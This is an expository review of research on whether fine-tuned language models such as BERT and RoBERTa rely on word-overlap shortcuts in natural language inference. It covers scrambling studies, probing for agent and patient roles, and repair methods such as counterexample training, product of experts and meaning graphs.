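On every task except CoLA, about 75% to 90% of the models' correct answers stayed correct after the words were shuffled. These figures slightly understate the models' sensitivity to word order, because a model that rejected every scrambled pair would still score 50%. Pham and colleagues therefore divide the drop in accuracy by the largest drop they would expect, 50 points, so that 0 means shuffling had no effect and 1 means accuracy fell to chance. The result is 0.99 for CoLA, 0.49 for RTE and 0.21 for QNLI.

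For sentiment, keeping the same answer is often reasonable, because a reader who sees "thrilling" in a scrambled film review can guess that the review was positive. Keeping it is less reasonable when the task is to detect duplicate questions. Half of the original Quora pairs were duplicates, so for accuracy to stay at 87% after the noun swap, the models must still have labelled at least 74% of those duplicates as duplicates. In PAWS, by comparison, only about a third of the Quora swaps kept their meaning.

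The CoLA result supports the missed connection hypothesis. When the same three pretrained models were fine-tuned to judge grammar, they labeled most of the shuffled sentences unacceptable, so they could evidently detect scrambled word order when the task required it. But detecting a scrambled sentence is much easier than working out who did what to whom, so the result is evidence about word order in a broad sense and not about agents and patients.

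*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) tested MNLI, which Pham and colleagues didn't. The study made 100 versions of each pair by scrambling both the premise and the hypothesis so that no word stayed in its original position. For 98.7% of the pairs, a large RoBERTa model trained on MNLI gave the correct label to at least one version. That figure means little, because a model that guessed at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

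RoBERTa's accuracy on scrambled versions of the pairs it had originally labeled correctly is a more useful figure. It averaged 70.7%. A model that ignored word order would score 100%, since scrambling doesn't change which words are present, and random guessing would score about 33%. InferSent, an older recurrent network, scored 84.2%. RoBERTa was therefore more sensitive to word order than InferSent, but scrambling changed its answer less often than one might expect from a model that uses word order to interpret sentences.

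Sinha and colleagues also gave two NLI experts 200 scrambled pairs, chosen because RoBERTa had labeled them all correctly. The experts labeled 58% and 38% of them correctly. Choosing the pairs this way exaggerates RoBERTa's advantage, but the result suggests that the model was using cues that people find hard to use.

As with CoLA, changing the training made a large difference. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa again with an extra loss term that rewarded uncertainty about scrambled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labeled scramble fell from 98% to 33%, about what a model would get by giving every scrambled pair the same label. Accuracy on normal MNLI pairs stayed at about 91%. The original model's insensitivity to word order was therefore not a fixed limit of its design.

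Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, deleted every noun from MNLI's training set and fine-tuned RoBERTa on what was left. "The doctor visited the lawyer" would become "The visited the", which gives no information about either participant. The model still scored 85.6% on normal test sentences, compared with 87.9% after training on the full sentences. A model can therefore learn almost everything it needs for MNLI's ordinary test from examples that don't show which noun is the agent.

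### Replies to the scrambling studies

A correct answer to a scrambled sentence doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge of word order. The model might reconstruct the likely sentence from its words, as people can with "chew", "bones" and "dogs". Sinha and colleagues suggest that models may partly do this, using what they know about each word. They found some evidence for it in RoBERTa, which was more likely to give the correct label when scrambling left words next to the parts of speech that usually surround them.

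Researchers have also pretrained models on scrambled text. Sinha and colleagues mention a study from the same period in which such models did nearly as well as those trained on normal text. In 2022, Abdou and colleagues replied that models trained on scrambled text still retain some information about word order. If so, their good scores don't prove that the tasks can be done without any of that information.

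Papadimitriou and colleagues argued in 2022 that models do use word order when it matters. Most natural sentences are not reversible, so scrambling them mainly measures how often word order is needed. Researchers can test whether a model is able to use word order by giving it reversible sentences.

The two replies make it unlikely that these models lack word order altogether, but they don't explain why BERT fails on HANS, where order matters. Fine-tuning on MNLI could have led BERT not to use information that the pretrained model had.

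### Copies of one model that learn different rules

The 100 BERT runs directly show the effect of fine-tuning, because every copy started from the same pretrained model. Gaps in that model therefore can't explain why some copies did so much better than others on argument swaps. However, every copy failed nearly all the reversed passives. That could be because the pretrained model lacked the knowledge or because fine-tuning on MNLI never led any copy to use it.

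Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared where these copies ended up on the loss surface. This surface can be pictured as a landscape where each point is a possible setting of a model's parameters and the height is the loss. Training moves the model downhill. Two copies with equally low loss may be in the same valley or in two valleys separated by a ridge.

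To find out which, Juneja and colleagues mixed the parameters of two copies, A and B:

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the full parameter lists of the two copies, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Moving α from 0 to 1 traces a straight line from B to A. At each step, the researchers measured the mixed model's loss on ordinary MNLI examples. If the loss rises above the weighted average of the losses at the two ends, there is a barrier. For example, if both copies have a loss of 0.5 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.8, the barrier is at least 0.3 high.

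Juneja and colleagues first compared the five copies that did best on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap pairs with the five that did worst. Barriers were low between copies in the same group and high between copies in different groups. They then divided the copies into two clusters using only the barriers measured on MNLI, and a copy's cluster predicted its HANS score well. Ordinary MNLI data could therefore help reveal which copies relied on lexical overlap, even though their MNLI accuracy was almost the same.

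Models in the better cluster still relied on a shortcut. They were less likely to follow the lexical overlap heuristic but more likely to follow the constituent heuristic, which requires some knowledge of sentence structure. Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the larger, better cluster as aware of syntax and the smaller one as treating sentences more like unordered sets of words. They rejected the explanation that the better cluster was aware only of word position, because cluster membership poorly predicted reliance on the subsequence heuristic.

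*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) points out that even the "generalizing" copies scored at most 50% on the lexical overlap pairs. So neither valley contains a model that has mastered the test. The models in the two valleys differ in which shortcuts they use, or in how they mix shortcuts with grammar.

Longer training doesn't necessarily move a model out of the shortcut cluster. Juneja and colleagues tracked models during training on the Quora question pairs and used PAWS to identify those that relied on shared words. Some shortcut models near the boundary moved toward the better cluster later in training, but those near the center of the shortcut cluster became more firmly part of it. More of the same data would probably not help them, although different data might.

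Brown and colleagues used the same 100 copies to find where in the network the two groups diverge. BERT processes a sentence in 12 successive layers. They joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another and measured the combined model's accuracy on MNLI. When the first copy supplied only the early layers, accuracy hardly depended on which group each copy came from. When it supplied more than three quarters of the layers, accuracy dropped noticeably if the copies came from different groups, but hardly at all if they came from the same group.

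This suggests that the copies process sentences similarly until the last few layers and differ mainly in how they use the result. It fits the missed connection hypothesis, because the shortcut models seem to have early features similar to those of the better ones. But Brown and colleagues measured the combined models only on MNLI, which rarely tests who did what to whom. Early layers could be interchangeable on MNLI and still differ in how well they represent roles.

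### Looking for agents and patients inside a model

A more direct approach is to look in the model's internal activity for information about roles. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every word or word piece in a sentence, and one of these lists can represent the whole sentence. Denning and colleagues compared such representations in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used versions without fine-tuning because they wanted to know what models learn just from predicting words.

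Denning and colleagues found that an active sentence's representation is closer to its argument swap than to its passive paraphrase, but the representation could still encode the roles, since they might affect only a small part of it. In a second experiment, they therefore trained a simple classifier to find that part. They wrote 1,200 sentences about someone giving something to someone else, using twelve constructions, including actives, passives and clefts. The classifier used the representations of two sentences to predict whether the same person was the giver in both. They trained it on ten of the constructions and tested it on the other two, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing how roles look in one construction.

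Guessing would score 50%, and most of the results were below 60%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its score ranged from 32% to almost 100% depending on which constructions were in the test. Scores from a reliable representation of roles shouldn't vary that much. For comparison, about 70% of people rated a pair with matching roles as more similar than a pair with reversed roles.

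The result was different for attention heads, whose weights set how much each word draws on the others. A classifier scored 79% using the weights of one head in BERT's eleventh layer, and several other heads also did well. In the best head, the verb's attention weight on the agent was higher than on the patient in most of the constructions, including passives. Denning and colleagues tested only BERT this way because the other three models can't attend to later words.

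This makes it harder to argue that BERT makes errors on passives because it learned nothing about them in pretraining. At least one part of the pretrained network distinguishes agents from patients in passives. But that information is much weaker in the representation of the whole sentence, which the output layer uses for NLI. Fine-tuning would have to bring the information from the attention heads into that representation, and training on MNLI does little to encourage this. A model can therefore compute something in one place without making it easily available where it is needed, so the distinction between lacking knowledge and not using it is less sharp than the two hypotheses suggest.

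A classifier can find information that the model never uses, and Denning and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether these heads affect the model's predictions. Their classifier could also find only fairly simple patterns, so it may have missed roles that the sentence representations encode in a more complicated way.

### Comparing models with brain scans

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, tested whether sentences that a model represents as similar also produce similar activity in the human brain. They wrote 108 sentences in six groups. One group included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", versions with a changed verb or added details, and versions with swapped roles, such as "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read all the sentences in a brain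 scanner.

For every pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the brain activity was and how similar each model's representations were, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs had the same similarity ranking in the model and the brain, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

Over all 5,778 pairs, every type of model had a positive correlation with the brain, but most of these pairs contain quite different words. The 918 pairs from within the same group share many words and are a better test of sentence structure. The table gives the average correlations for those pairs in the brain's language areas:

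| Type of model | What it represents | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | the words, without their order | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | the sentence, as a list of numbers | −0.045 |
| Graph | the relations between concepts | 0.047 |
| Hybrid | the words, grouped by role | 0.070 |

The negative figure for the word average means that the pairs it treated as most similar tended to produce less similar brain activity. Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's chat models, did significantly better than the word average but significantly worse than the hybrid. They tended to treat a role swap as a small change, comparable to replacing a word or adding a detail. Both the brain and the two models that explicitly represent structure treated it as a larger change.

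Even the best correlation is low. Fodor and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the sentences were, and on the same 918 pairs these ratings had almost zero correlation with brain activity. Yet people clearly understand the difference between the cameraman bringing the equipment and the director bringing the cameraman. A low correlation with brain activity therefore can't by itself show that a model has failed to understand a sentence.

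*Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) lists the five transformers as ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and OpenAI's embeddings. The researchers used them to turn sentences into lists of numbers, not to answer questions. The hybrid model relied on GPT-4 to label each word's role. That model's success suggests that GPT-4 could identify roles well enough to be useful when asked, whatever GPT-4's internal representations looked like.

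Neither Fodor and colleagues nor Denning and colleagues measured whether a model answers questions about agents and patients correctly. Denning and colleagues deliberately avoided prompts, because a model might fail by misunderstanding the question or succeed by using a shallow rule. That is a good reason to study representations, but the results can't predict a chat model's score on a who-did-what test, because a model could represent a sentence and the same sentence with agent and patient swapped as very similar and still use the small difference to answer correctly.

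Murphy (2026) argues in *No country for old linguists* that similarity between a model's representations and brain activity can help narrow down theories of how each works, but does not by itself identify a mechanism. To find out whether a particular attention head or layer is responsible for an answer about who did what to whom, a researcher would have to change its activity and see whether the answer changes.

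## Retraining a model and checking that the shortcut is gone

Min, McCoy and colleagues changed BERT's answers by adding a few hundred argument swaps to MNLI, but the swaps may mostly have taught it to reject reordered words. Any retraining can replace one invalid rule with another that happens to pass the test. To remove a shortcut, researchers have mainly either added training examples on which it fails or changed the loss on the existing examples so that the model gains less from it.

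### Adding counterexamples

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs, about 8% of the size of MNLI's training set, from the thirty patterns in HANS. They then retrained their four models on MNLI and the new pairs together. None of the new pairs appears in HANS, and half of them are exceptions to the overlap rule. This makes the rule nearly useless on pairs with full overlap, where its accuracy falls from 89% in MNLI alone to 53% in the combined set.

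The table gives the retrained models' accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in HANS, and their accuracy on MNLI before and after:

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MNLI, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 26% | 74% | 100% | 72.4% → 66.0% |
| ESIM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.3% → 77.6% |
| SPINN | 90% | 100% | 100% | 67.0% → 63.9% |
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.1% → 84.4% |

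All four models also got at least 92% of the entailed pairs right in every group. Decomposable Attention still got most of the non-entailed overlap pairs wrong because it receives no information about word order, which more data can't supply. Training on the new pairs also lowered its MNLI accuracy by more than six points.

BERT's perfect score is weak evidence that retraining removed the shortcut. HANS is a challenge set for a model trained on MNLI, but it is an ordinary test set for a model trained on examples from the same templates. BERT could score 100% by learning which label goes with each of the thirty templates.

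### Leaving patterns out of the training data

To check for this, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the thirty patterns and then testing the model on those six. The table compares BERT's accuracy after ordinary training on MNLI with its accuracy after this training. For most constructions, they left out the entailed and non-entailed versions in the same run, but for passives and conjunctions they left them out in separate runs.

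| Construction | Left out | Non-entailed pairs, before and after | Entailed pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | both versions | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clause | both versions | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Adverb ("probably", "certainly") | both versions | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Clause after a verb ("said", "remembered") | both versions | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
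| Clause after "unless" or "because" | both versions | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
| Main clause beside an "unless" or "although" clause | both versions | 0% → 17% | 100% → 97% |
| Passive | one at a time | 0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Conjunction | one at a time | 39% → 8% | 77% → 100% |

The first three rows look like real improvements. For instance, none of the added examples contained "probably" or "certainly", yet BERT mostly rejected the conclusion after "probably" and accepted it after "certainly". McCoy and colleagues suggest that the added examples had taught it to stop treating every clause in the premise as true and to use the meaning of the adverb instead.

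The row for "unless" and "because" is different. BERT's accuracy on the "unless" pairs doubled, but it also began to wrongly reject almost every "because" pair, such as "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" and "The banker ran". It had apparently learned to answer "non-entailment" for both kinds of clause, so the improvement on the "unless" pairs isn't evidence that it understood them better.

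On passives, BERT scored 0% in both runs. In the run that left out the entailed passives, the training data still contained passives with the roles reversed, all labeled *non-entailment*. BERT rejected every entailed passive, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means *non-entailment*. In the other run, the training data contained only entailed passives, and BERT accepted every reversed one. In each run, BERT seems to have learned the passive as a new shortcut. This is a harsh test because the training data supported the wrong rule, but MNLI supports the overlap rule in much the same way.

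BERT also went from 0% to 100% on argument swaps after training on data that contained none. That data also left out pairs like "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" and "The judges saw the athlete", where the hypothesis does follow from the premise. Accuracy on those pairs fell from 98% to 20%. Both kinds of hypothesis reorder the premise's words, so a model that rejected reordered hypotheses, except after a passive, would get the swaps right and these pairs wrong.

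### What a repaired model has to pass

These results suggest a minimum standard for testing a repair. Consider three imaginary models, all of which score 100% on the patterns they were retrained on:

| What the model does | Patterns in its training data | New patterns where the shortcut is wrong | New patterns where the shortcut is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the templates and applies the overlap rule to everything else | 100% | 0% | 100% |
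| Remembers the templates and answers "non-entailment" to any other pair with full overlap | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Works out who did what to whom | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first model still has the old shortcut, which can be detected only with new patterns where that shortcut fails. The second has the opposite shortcut, which shows up only on patterns where the old one gave the right answer. A retrained model therefore has to be tested on both kinds of pattern.

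Accuracy on MNLI can't replace the last column, even though the overlap rule is usually correct on MNLI. So few MNLI pairs have full overlap that a model that started rejecting all of them would lose only about half a percentage point of accuracy, assuming the test data have the same mix as the training data.

The test is more convincing when it uses sentence patterns from outside HANS. McCoy and colleagues used comparisons written by Dasgupta and colleagues, in which "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" does not imply "the dog is not more nasty than the cat". HANS contains no comparisons and uses different vocabulary. After retraining, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Its accuracy on the entailed pairs was 100% both before and after, so it had not simply become more likely to predict non-entailment.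 McCoy and colleagues suspect that the short sentences improved more because most sentences in HANS are short. If so, what BERT learned depends partly on how closely a sentence resembles the training examples.

The comparisons also reverse the order of the two nouns, so a model that rejected reordered hypotheses would improve on them too. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because it comes from comparing single runs.

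### Product of experts

Another way to keep the test independent is to train on nothing that resembles it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, independently proposed training on the original data with a different loss. The method, called a product of experts, has three steps:

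1. Train a weak model that can use little besides the shortcut. For HANS, Clark and colleagues gave the weak model only features based on the words the two sentences share. One of He and colleagues' weak models used the shared and unshared words, the difference in length and the presence of a negation. It scored 65% on MNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 35%.
2. Keep the weak model fixed and train the main model on their combined prediction. For each label *y*, multiply the two probabilities, then divide by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1:

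   p(y) = p_main(y) × p_shortcut(y) / Σ p_main(k) × p_shortcut(k), where the sum runs over all the labels *k*.

The loss depends on this combined probability, but training adjusts only the main model.
3. Discard the weak model and use the main model alone.

Suppose that, for a pair with full overlap, the weak model gives *entailment* a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The main model, at the start of training, gives each label one third. Multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 again. If the pair really is an entailment, the combined loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11, while the main model's loss on its own would be −ln(1/3), or about 1.10. Because the weak model already predicts the correct label, the main model has little loss left to reduce on this pair.

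The influence of an example on the main model depends on how quickly the loss changes as the model raises its score for the correct label. That rate is 1 minus the correct label's probability in the loss. The table compares the entailed pair with an argument swap whose correct label is *neutral*:

| Pair | Weak model's probability for the correct label | Influence in ordinary training | Influence with the product |
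|---|---|---|---|
| Full overlap, entailment | 0.90 | 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 | 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 |
| Argument swap, neutral | 0.05 | 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |

In ordinary training the two pairs count equally at this stage, but with the product the swap counts nine and a half times as much as the other pair. He and colleagues show that the main model learns nothing from a pair that the weak model solves with certainty. Training proceeds as usual when the weak model gives every label the same probability.

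The main model could still learn the shortcut, but that would now increase its loss. Suppose that 90% of pairs with full overlap are entailments and 5% have each of the other labels, just as the weak model predicts. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the average combined loss is about 0.39. If it copies the weak model's probabilities, the combined probability of *entailment* rises to 0.994, which is far too high when only 90% of these pairs are entailments, and the average loss rises to about 0.58. To get below 0.39, the main model has to use a feature that separates the exceptions from the entailments. Word order could be one such feature.

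### How well it works, and how it can overcorrect

The gains in 2019 were modest. Clark and colleagues trained BERT several times with each method and measured its accuracy on HANS over both labels:

| Training method | Average | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 58.0% | 66.0% |
| Reweighted examples | 69.2% | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 60.6% | 71.5% |
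| Product with adjustable trust | 64.0% | 57.5% | 68.0% |
| Adjustable trust with a penalty | 66.2% | 60.6% | 68.6% |

Reweighting is a simpler method that multiplies each example's loss by 1 minus the weak model's probability for the correct label. If the weak model uses the shortcut to give the correct label a probability of 0.90, the example gets a weight of 0.10. On BERT, reweighting did at least as well as the product. Clark and colleagues point out that reweighting needs at least a few examples on which the shortcut fails, because those are the ones it emphasizes.

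The other two methods address a flaw in the product. Its mathematical justification assumes that, among examples with the same correct label, the shortcut feature is unrelated to everything else in the example. To test what happens when this assumption is false, Clark and colleagues added artificial clues to MNLI. In 80% of the training examples, the hypothesis began with a number that usually matched the label, and ended with "0". In the rest, the first number was random and the hypothesis ended with "1". The weak model received only the first number as input, so its predictions couldn't reflect whether that number was reliable.

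The main model could tell from the final "1", and it learned to offset the weak model's bad predictions by favoring other labels. When Clark and colleagues then used the main model alone, it gave the label suggested by the first number an average probability of only 22.5% on such examples, compared with 33% for a model that ignored the number. Similarly, a main model that could detect when the word-overlap rule was likely to fail could learn to treat overlap as evidence against entailment, and then reject hypotheses that follow from the premise.

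To solve this, Clark and colleagues let the main model set how much weight to give the weak model's prediction for each example. This fixed the artificial case, raising the figure to 34.5%, but did worse than the plain product on HANS. The main model can also learn to give the weak model no weight and learn the shortcut itself. The penalty in the last row discourages that, but Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they chose its strength using the test set because they had no suitable development data. Choosing settings this way is a mild form of training to the test, even if no test item is in the training data.

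The product can also reduce accuracy on ordinary data. He and colleagues found some loss on the original test sets, especially for Decomposable Attention and ESIM. They expected this, because the method discourages the model from using cues that work on such data and reduces the influence of many training examples. Deleting every example that the weak model got right reduced accuracy much more.

### Finding and checking shortcuts automatically

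A researcher has to know the shortcut before building a weak model for it. *UNMASK*, from August 2026, describes a system that finds candidate shortcuts automatically. GPT-4o reads 5,000 MNLI pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, for example by checking whether the two sentences share more than two words. The system repairs faulty code, merges duplicates and keeps patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. These steps reduced 625 proposals to ten.

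The system then tests in two stages whether a trained model uses each pattern. It first selects pairs that have the pattern but not the label the pattern suggests. A model that relies on the pattern should give the suggested label to these pairs unusually often.

In the second stage, GPT-4o edits each pair to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the edited pair without seeing the intended answer. The system accepts the edit only if this label matches the intended one. It then measures how much the edit lowers the tested model's probability for the suggested label. The pattern counts as verified if the average drop is statistically significant and exceeds 3 percentage points.

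Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing the three overlap patterns lowered the probability of *entailment* by 11 to 15 points on average. The pattern most strongly associated with its label, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, failed for both models. The average drop for that pattern was about 7 points, but with only 27 usable pairs, the test may have been too small to detect a real effect.

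The editing may also introduce errors. A person who checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits judged that five had changed the correct label, usually by making a statement slightly weaker or narrower. If one edit in ten turns an entailment into a neutral pair, even a model with no shortcuts could show a drop of up to 10 points. The five cases were borderline, so the distortion is probably smaller, but the measured drops may still overstate how much BERT relies on overlap. When several patterns occur in the same pair, the system removes them together, so the drop for one pattern can include the effect of others.

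The verified patterns then become the input of the weak model in a product of experts. The table gives BERT's average accuracy over three training runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Test | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap | 9.5% ± 9.8 | 54.3% ± 18.9 |
| HANS, non-entailed subsequence | 1.4% ± 1.2 | 15.3% ± 2.7 |
| HANS, non-entailed constituent | 5.3% ± 0.9 | 29.0% ± 1.9 |
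| MNLI | 84.6% ± 0.2 | 83.7% ± 0.3 |

The training data contained no HANS-like pairs, so the gain on lexical overlap is more impressive than a similar gain from added templates would be. Accuracy on MNLI fell by less than one point. The improvement is probably real, since it is about 3.6 times its standard error, but its size is very uncertain because the three runs scored 37%, 51% and 75%.

The overall HANS scores imply that accuracy on entailed pairs fell from about 99% to 95%, so the model did not improve simply by labeling every pair as non-entailed. But *UNMASK* reports only one score for each group of non-entailed pairs. The 54% average on lexical overlap could hide a complete failure on reversed passives, which none of the earlier 100 BERT runs could handle.

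It is also unclear how much the elaborate search for patterns contributes. When the researchers instead built the weak model from the ten words most strongly associated with labels, BERT scored 40% on the non-entailed overlap pairs in a single run, which is within the range of the three runs above. RoBERTa had less room to improve, because it already scored 80.5% on these pairs after ordinary training. The product raised this to 88.4%.

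*UNMASK* also retrained only BERT's output layer on a balanced selection of examples. This reduced MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points without making BERT more robust. The result is consistent with Denning and colleagues' finding that information about agents and patients is weak in the sentence representation, which is the output layer's only input.

### Describing the shortcut in words

A researcher training a language model can also describe the shortcut in plain English and use the description during training. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* demonstrates this with a small arithmetic puzzle. Every training example has two inputs and an answer, such as 8 and 12 with the answer 10. The rule could be "add 2 to the first number" or "subtract 2 from the second", because both fit every example. The researchers supply a sentence saying that only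 the first number matters.

Each example then contributes three losses: one for the example alone, one with correct advice before it, and one with misleading advice before it. Training lowers the first two and raises the third, so the model learns not to produce the training answer when following the wrong rule. The test items contain no advice. On those where the two rules give different answers, Llama 3.1 8B's answers followed the intended rule 96% of the time, compared with 65% after ordinary fine-tuning.

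The effect was smaller on a more realistic task, in which the model diagnosed patients from written cases. Some cases included an early suggestion that was right 70% of the time in training but always misleading in the test. Accuracy on the misleading cases rose from 37.0% to 45.2%. The same model scored 68.2% on those cases without the suggestion, so the suggestion still strongly influenced its answers. Simply putting both kinds of advice in the training instructions reduced accuracy on the misleading cases to 20.7%.

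### Training on a model's own examples

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, which could strengthen shortcuts. A model that has learned the overlap rule might write examples that follow it more closely than its own training data did. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They trained one copy on MNLI to write new pairs and had it produce about 1.8 million. They then trained other copies on between zero and about 392,000 MNLI examples, followed by up to 73,080 of the synthetic pairs, and tested them on MNLI and HANS.

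By their counts, full overlap occurs in 1.5% of the synthetic pairs and 0.6% of the original ones. The overlap rule is only slightly more reliable in the synthetic data, where it is right on 91.7% of the full-overlap pairs, compared with 89.9% in the original data. The synthetic data therefore contain more examples that fit the shortcut and also more exceptions to it.

Zhang and Pavlick expected accuracy to rise on MNLI and fall on HANS. Only the copy that started with 20,000 MNLI examples clearly showed this pattern. The copy that started with the full training set also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. In most settings, adding original data raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than adding the same amount of synthetic data.

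When Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic pairs so that every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did, accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs fell toward zero, which shows that the experiment could detect a strong effect. Unselected synthetic data did much less harm, at least when the model that wrote them had been trained on MNLI. But they did not remove the shortcut either, so a developer who wants a model to write counterexamples has to ask for them specifically and check the labels.

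### Adding meaning graphs

If a model ignores who did what to whom, one might simply tell it. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, added an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) to each sentence. An AMR is a graph of the events in a sentence and the role of each participant. For "The judge advised the scientist", it marks the judge as the one advising and the scientist as the one receiving the advice. A program produced the graphs, and BERT trained on MNLI with the sentences, the graphs or both. The results are averages of ten runs:

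| BERT's input | MNLI | HANS | Share of HANS pairs labeled "entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84% | 52% | 95% |
| Graphs written out as text | 74% | 51% | 98% |
| Sentences and written-out graphs | 83% | 47% | 13% |

With graphs alone, BERT accepted more of the HANS pairs than before, although every graph marks the roles explicitly. The two graphs for an argument swap still contain the same people and event, so a model can apply a version of the overlap rule to them too. Training on MNLI does little to make a model use the roles, whether they come from word order or from labels in a graph.

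Combining sentences and graphs gave BERT the opposite bias, so it rejected most pairs. Its accuracy on HANS hardly changed, because the test contains equal numbers of both labels. It accepted only about 10% of the entailed pairs and 16% of the non-entailed ones, as calculated from the two figures in the last row.

Min, Yang and Wein also gave the graphs to GPT-4o in a prompt, without any training. Its accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI, so the gain on HANS alone doesn't show that the repair succeeded. GPT-4o had become more likely to answer "no" on both, and the additional "no" answers must have been mostly right on HANS and mostly wrong on MNLI.

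The researchers conclude that the graphs exaggerate differences in wording. "Everything you're looking for is available" and "everything can be found" mean nearly the same thing, but their graphs have little in common. A small difference between two sentences in HANS often changes who did what, but in ordinary text people frequently say the same thing in different words. A model that treats every difference as important will therefore reject many valid conclusions.
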